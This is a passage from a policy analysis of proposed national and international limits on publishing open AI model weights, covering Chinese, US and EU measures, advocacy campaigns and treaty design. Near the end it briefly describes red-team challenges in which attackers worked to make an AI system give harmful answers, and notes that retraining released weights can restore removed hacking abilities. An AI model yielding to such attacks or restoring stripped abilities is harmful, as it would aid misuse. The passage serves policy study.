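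Chinese companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have weaker offensive hacking abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These cuts help only if outsiders can't easily retrain the models to regain the abilities. Alibaba also launched the newest version of its flagship Qwen without publishing the weights. The draft may not be the reason, because Alibaba had also kept some earlier flagships closed, such as Qwen3-Max in 2025.

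The draft hasn't stopped releases of strong models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which soon became the leading open-weight model, 19 days after the registration rule took effect. This fits well with Thorbecke's view that Beijing is showing it could stop the outflow without actually stopping it.

ChinaTalk sorts the proposed controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. The Commerce Ministry emphasises the second, and says non-state attackers who acquired such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity". Treaty advocates make a similar argument. But a rule that also protects trade secrets lets officials refuse a licence for reasons unrelated to safety, and foreign governments can't easily tell which reason applied.

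### The American debate about Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made it a priority to "encourage open-source and open-weight AI", as VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* reported. Under the plan, developers decide whether to publish their models, and the government is to create good conditions for open ones. The plan went further than the Biden administration's wait-and-see position a year earlier, set out in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which also raised the possibility of compulsory audits.

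The administration has done more to restrict foreigners' access to closed models. Its June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Jacob Helberg, the official who designed the government's Pax Silica supply-chain initiative, later said the curbs were meant to protect infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

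In Congress, the argument has been about Americans using Chinese models. Two House committees began an inquiry in April 2026 by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and they wrote to DoorDash in July. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes the DoorDash letter, in which the chairmen accept that companies choose these models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise. The chairmen asked for scrutiny of companies' reliance on the models, tailored safeguards in sensitive uses and stronger American alternatives.

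*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the figures in the committees' November report on how far the reliance has gone. In August, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The OpenRouter figures leave out companies that run the weights on their own servers, so the report warns that they could drastically understate total use. They also cover only one marketplace, whose customers may care more about price than most companies do.

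The report recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation. It also proposes a national open-weight programme with public computing power, shared testing and government contracts, and a lawful way for American developers to train on the outputs of American frontier models. Uren supports this plan but finds the report vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models. He notes that the companies the report studied already take precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats all model output as untrusted.

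Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes banning Chinese models and compares such a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It argues that the tariffs raised prices and reduced innovation in the United States, while Chinese cars advanced rapidly in other markets. The comparison fits a ban on use, which would affect only Americans. It is less relevant to a treaty that stopped publication everywhere, because Chinese developers could not supply the restricted models to other markets either.

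Even the stricter side of this debate therefore wants something other than a release ban. If Congress prohibited American companies from using Kimi K3, the model's weights would stay online, and a criminal could download them as easily as before. The two aims could also conflict, because the House report calls for American developers to publish stronger models, which a treaty with a low threshold would forbid.

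The security argument for a limit has some official support. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a government-backed counterterrorism centre found extremists increasingly using "uncensored" models without safety guardrails. A few lawmakers want to go much further than a limit on weights. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same article quotes President Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which makes a treaty run by a new international agency hard to imagine under his administration.

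### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Two days later, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, described an agreement to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't imply that it will cover only AI far beyond human ability.

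Explaining American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An international capability threshold would depend on shared testing methods, and the two governments can start work on these without promising anything about releasing weights.

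Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. The state news agency Xinhua reported a more general statement from Xi, who wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

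The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. Another meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to public accounts, the two sides have discussed testing, incident alerts and military decisions, but nobody has mentioned limits on publishing weights.

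APEC could bring in more countries. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) starts from APEC's digital and AI meeting on 23 July and asks whether a ban on open weights could work at all. APEC's 21 members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They decide by consensus, and their decisions aren't legally binding. APEC could therefore help members agree on tests, but a ban would need a separate treaty. The EU countries, India and the Gulf states are not members.

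### Europe and the 22 leaders

The EU has the strictest binding rules of the three, and they apply to open models sold or offered in Europe wherever the developer is based. The AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights under a free licence from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce those risks whether the weights are open or closed.

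The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, applies a version of marginal risk by exempting models from its security rules if they are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Each strong open release therefore loosens the code's requirements for closed developers, and a treaty limiting such releases would keep those requirements in place for longer.

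France has a particular interest in open models because Mistral, the leading European developer of them, is French. In November 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing strict rules for large models in the AI Act and proposing codes of conduct instead. At the AI summit it hosted in Paris in February 2025, France promoted a declaration in favour of open and inclusive AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign.

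European governments then divided over *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. German chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen endorsed it, as did the leaders of Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which remains open. As permanent members of the UN Security Council, all four could veto any enforcement there. France's absence would fit its wish to protect Mistral, but it may have had other reasons.

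The call is not binding. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. Mandatory testing would add a step before the launch of closed models, and it could limit the release of open models if governments decided that a model that fails must stay private. The signatories left that decision to negotiations that haven't begun.

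### Countries that build on other people's models

Many of the governments with the least influence over a ban would be the most affected by it. A country without a leading AI laboratory can rent a hosted model from abroad or build on published weights. Building on published weights has become a common way to gain digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the digital systems it depends on.

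National AI models are often built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it appeared in March 2026. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Abeja, which the same government programme funded, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, as did the team behind Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion. In the Gulf, a university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think reasoning model on Qwen in 2025, while some versions of Saudi Arabia's ALLaM started from Meta's Llama 2.

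Published weights protect these countries from a sudden loss of service. Nobody can switch off Rakuten's copy of DeepSeek V3 the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. A few days after that order, according to Stan, the G7 countries discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, which leaves open what happens to everyone else. But a downloaded model becomes outdated. If a treaty or a decision in Beijing prevents the release of the next DeepSeek model, Japan's developers will keep the old one and fall further behind every year.

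India has the same problem on a larger scale. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, the government listed "innovation over restraint" as a principle and saw no need for a new AI law. It also subsidises computing power for Indian developers. Many Indian businesses use DeepSeek or Qwen, and Shivam expects China's draft to make them uncertain about future releases, overseas hosting and commercial use. A treaty would be worse for these businesses because it would rule out the stronger models altogether.

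The Gulf states have money and energy but buy their chips from American companies. They also publish their own models, such as the Falcon series from Abu Dhabi. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call, so a government can evidently support testing and still be interested in open models. The country's plans for huge data centres with American partners could now be in doubt, because Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, Gulf governments would have more reason to want weights they could run on their own machines.

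### What each side might accept

China would lose the most from a ban on publication alone, which would leave the closed American companies free to continue as before. Beijing would probably ask for limits on American companies too, such as a cap on training or tests that closed models have to pass. It might also ask for advanced chips, but the United States doesn't seem willing to offer them. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales, and Trump said he would accept selling none.

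The United States would give up less under a ban on publication, because its strongest models are already closed. It would want proof that Chinese companies were complying and an arrangement that the two governments ran themselves. The MIRI draft's council, which has two members who each hold a veto, fits Trump's dislike of global regulators better than a UN institution does. But MIRI's training limit would stop the American companies whose lead his administration wants to preserve, and the inspections would place Chinese officials in their data centres.

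The two countries may be closer to agreeing on a compute threshold than on anything else. China's draft uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as do California's SB 53 and the abandoned American export rule, and ChinaTalk reports that the ministry referred to international practice in drafting its thresholds. A joint ban on releasing the weights of models above that threshold would barely affect China today, since none of its released models has come near it. American developers mostly keep the weights of their models above it private.

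A limit that demands so little would also change very little at first. It is a hundred times higher than MIRI's main threshold, and algorithmic progress would weaken it quickly. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year and a half. It could then lawfully release the weights, unless the two governments had agreed to lower the limit or add a capability test. The limit would be useful mainly for settling the principle and getting both governments used to checking each other's developers before the threshold began to matter.

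Europe might accept a limit if it had a vote on the threshold that Mistral would have to follow. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would also suit the EU better than a low compute limit, because the AI Act already requires developers to assess systemic risks, so the Commission would have less to rewrite.

Countries that build on others' models have less power to block a treaty among the leading developers, but their cooperation would matter for hosting, chip sales and inspections. They would need a dependable substitute for the models they lost. The September call asks for scientific expertise and trusted testing in every region, which would help these countries judge foreign models but wouldn't give them one to use. A stronger offer would let each member's government run a restricted model in its own data centres, under agreed security rules. It could then keep its hospitals and ministries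 running even if the supplier's government later decided to stop sharing the model. But each country would hold a full copy of the weights, and every copy would add a place they could leak from.

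## How advocates plan to win adoption

No major government has asked for an international ban on releasing weights, so advocates first have to persuade governments to support one. Most advocates campaign for a ban on building superintelligence and say little about open weights. They are trying to win over legislators, the public, worried staff at AI companies, and the leaders of the United States and China.

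### One legislator at a time

ControlAI, the organisation behind *A Narrow Path*, briefs politicians individually. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, meet them to explain the risk of extinction from AI, and ask them to sign a short statement. They expect each signature to make signing safer for the next politician. Once enough have signed, ControlAI asks them to raise the issue in debates, table amendments and back a prohibition.

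In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes building support among lawmakers in Britain, where she gave most of the briefings. Aides and MPs warned her at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues.

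By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the work over sixteen months. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Its two writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. The table uses their figures but counts only Westminster politicians, to make the campaigns comparable.

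| Campaign | What supporters backed | Westminster supporters | Months | Supporters per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, from 2024 | A statement on extinction risk and binding AI rules | 93 | 16 | 5.8 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 66 | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |

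ControlAI ranks third of the four on this count. But the others began with an issue that most politicians already knew, and signing a motion commits an MP to very little. The Big Ask also ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's campaign has not yet produced one.

ControlAI drafted a bill that would ban superintelligence in Britain and commit the government to seeking an international ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government replied that this was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November as the date of the bill's next debate and describes much further progress as unlikely, because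 bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

ControlAI's support is mostly among backbenchers, while ministers decide government policy. By lgonza's count, British ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The group's lobbying is also spreading abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026 and credits the group's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. Canadian politicians have signed a version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* that asks for an international "trust but verify" system to prohibit superintelligence.

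The British statement doesn't mention open weights, but the bill might still affect them. The bill would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to developing superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A minister could argue that the published weights of a strong model are such an input, because other developers can train them further.

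### The American bill and the votes it needs

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar bill in Congress that comes closer to regulating the release of weights. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Posting weights for download is distribution in the ordinary sense of the word, so it would presumably need authorisation.

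The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and officials would adjust that threshold every year (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department had written its safety rules. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below the threshold, so Americans could keep adapting it. They could not adapt a published model above the threshold, even though its weights would still be online and developers in other countries could use them freely.

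The ban on superintelligence itself could also affect open models. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar extend the ban to any system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so regulators would have to judge it by what other people could turn it into. According to the summary, the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

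The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get. But President Trump told the UN in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*), and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even with every Democrat in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

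Public opinion is friendlier to AI regulation. Wiblin reports that 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, and that four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. But none of these figures measures support for limits on publishing weights, and a voter who wants safety rules may also like free models.

Wiblin expects both parties to support narrower measures, such as stronger chip export controls and requiring companies to protect their weights from Chinese theft. Better chip controls would help with a later treaty, which would rely on controlling hardware. Rules against theft wouldn't stop a company from publishing its own weights, but they would establish in law that the weights themselves can be dangerous.

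### Statements, company insiders and protest

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely, and strong public support. It has more than 136,000 signatures, according to *Cheat sheet*, a briefing sheet for volunteer campaigners. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Such a list shows politicians in both parties that they would not be alone in supporting a prohibition. However, the statement doesn't commit signatories to a particular treaty, set a compute threshold or mention weights.

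In 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for restraint too. Employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies, then cooperation among governments. The idea is that a company will slow down only if it can see that its rivals are slowing too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. Miotti objects that slowing the approach to superintelligence would not remove the danger, and that only a worldwide prohibition would.

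Open models are only months behind closed ones, so open developers who hadn't agreed to a six-month pause could nearly catch up during it. The companies that paused would then have a commercial reason to want limits on open releases, a motive their critics already suspect.

PauseAI relies on public protest to attract press coverage and new members, who then write to their representatives. In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who later led PauseAI's American branch, organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office specifically about open weights, opposing what she called "irreversible proliferation". Meta went on to release Llama 3 in April 2024. PauseAI held demonstrations in 13 countries before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixty British politicians signed its August 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge.

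The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments accept higher economic costs once they treat a technology as a security matter, which suggests why the campaigns may be gaining ground. But security officials may not share the campaigners' goals. They may prefer to keep the strongest models for their own country and deny them to rivals, as the American order against Anthropic's models did in June.

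### A US-China core, reached in stages

MIRI's researchers would start with an agreement between the United States and China, which could then draw in other countries by controlling access to chips. A common objection is that no superpower would hand over power it might never get back. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders will act once they understand the danger. The plan therefore depends on first persuading leaders of the danger, which ControlAI and the protesters are trying to do.

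Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path, which they offer as a hypothetical example:

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before major training runs.
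3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds superintelligence with those methods.

The real talks don't follow this order. The two governments are discussing incident alerts and common testing methods, which resemble parts of the second stage, but they have made no joint declaration like the one in the first stage.

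None of the stages covers publishing weights, and the yearly reports would explicitly exclude them. Scher and colleagues mention weights only among the steps governments could take now, where they suggest joint American and Chinese standards. That suggestion is the most specific request about open weights from any of these campaigns. States could also extend the second stage's warning to releases, so that each government hears about a large upload before it happens. This would place little burden on developers and wouldn't require agreement on a ban.

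### What carried the landmine treaty

The campaign against anti-personnel mines is a tempting model because it won a treaty in five years. Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. In 1996, UN talks that worked by consensus produced only new restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed it.

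The campaign to ban landmines had the advantage that victims could be photographed and many soldiers considered the weapon of limited use. It also didn't need the great powers. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, the negotiators refused, and the treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty could work without them because a country that gives up mines protects civilians wherever its own army fights, whatever other armies do.

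A ban on releasing weights has none of the three advantages. Superintelligence has no victims yet, and published models are useful to millions of people. A group of willing states could copy the Ottawa method, perhaps starting with the 22 leaders who signed the September call, but people in those states could still download whatever American and Chinese companies published. MIRI's plan to begin with the two leading countries fits this problem better, but it gives up the speed that the Ottawa process gained by going ahead without reluctant powers.

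The landmine treaty influenced some countries outside it, and trade in the mines fell sharply. But the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A state that left a weights treaty and published a model would make it available worldwide, whereas a state that leaves the mine treaty can start laying mines again without spreading them to every other country.

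### Whether to campaign against open weights by name

Advocates of low training limits have to decide whether to tell people that these limits would also end new releases of powerful open models. Those who would rather not mention this can argue that a ban on training such models already prevents their release. Bringing up weights would add opponents, including academics and non-profits that might otherwise support a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez advises campaigners to protect the essential parts of a policy and not to lose its approval over a minor detail, and a separate clause on weights could be such a detail.

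California's experience offers some support for this view. SB 1047, which would have made developers answer for what others did with their models, provoked a backlash from open-source developers and was vetoed. SB 53, which dropped that duty, became law a year later. But SB 53 was milder in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much the open-weights issue mattered.

SB 1047 also shows the weakness of keeping quiet about open weights. The bill didn't forbid publishing weights, but open-source developers fought it because they worked out how it would affect them. The companies that signed the July letter on open weights can do the same with a treaty draft. García Martínez also tells campaigners to give every audience the same message. A politician who had signed up to stop superintelligence might feel misled on hearing from Hugging Face that the treaty would also block a model that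 runs on a home computer. Miotti says his organisation's American bill would let other AI development continue. That is harder to say of his 2023 treaty or the MIRI draft, whose limits of 10²⁴ FLOP are below the training compute of many ordinary models.

A limit on training alone would still let companies release the weights of closed models they have already trained. Advocates who never mention weights will find it hard to ask for a clause against this. Whether they disclose a training limit's effect on open models matters more at lower thresholds. At 10²⁶ FLOP, they could disclose it and lose little support, since no Chinese open model is known to come near that threshold. At 10²⁴ FLOP, disclosure would lose them far more support, but hiding the effect would also mislead far more people.

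### When a ban should end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years under Article XIV, but any amendment would need the consensus of the Executive Council. Some AI safety researchers object that this is not an exit plan. They would rather let governments keep building stronger AI slowly, under joint control. They argue that a halt that also slows safety research delays the discoveries that would justify ending it. Some of them have run war games of a long halt, and the arrangement often broke down. Defenders answer that the draft's governing body could approve new development once someone made a convincing safety case, and that people who know more will be better able to write the conditions for it.

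*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier treaties end, including those on nuclear arms, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None specified when its purpose would be fulfilled, and their provisions on ending mostly covered states that want to leave early. The paper then grades possible conditions for loosening an AI agreement, partly on whether meeting each condition would mean that the risks had really fallen and partly on how easily all parties could verify that it had been met.

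| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Proven progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke recommends a mixture: a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft. He chose four months because a member might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

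The two plans differ most in what happens if the parties disagree. The ban continues under the MIRI draft, but under Finke's plan it would end unless the parties agreed to extend it, so either the United States or China could end it by refusing. A fixed compute limit would also loosen over the five years. At the threefold yearly rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then allow what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

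A fixed end date is riskier for a ban on publishing weights than for a ban on training. If states let training resume too early, they could order companies to stop again, but renewing the treaty wouldn't recover weights that had already been published. Companies could also train models up to the limit and hold them ready to publish on the day the ban expired.

Finke's conditions would also need changing for open weights. Without logs, officials often couldn't tell whether an open model had contributed to an incident, so a period without known incidents would be weaker evidence of safety. He also describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None of them succeeded on all ten tasks, but several people did within five days after the developers opened the challenge to the public. Even a system that withstood such a test would be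 safe only against people typing requests, not against someone with its weights. States could therefore lift the limits in two steps, allowing stronger hosted models once they withstood attacks of this kind and allowing publication only after tests in which the attackers could retrain the model.
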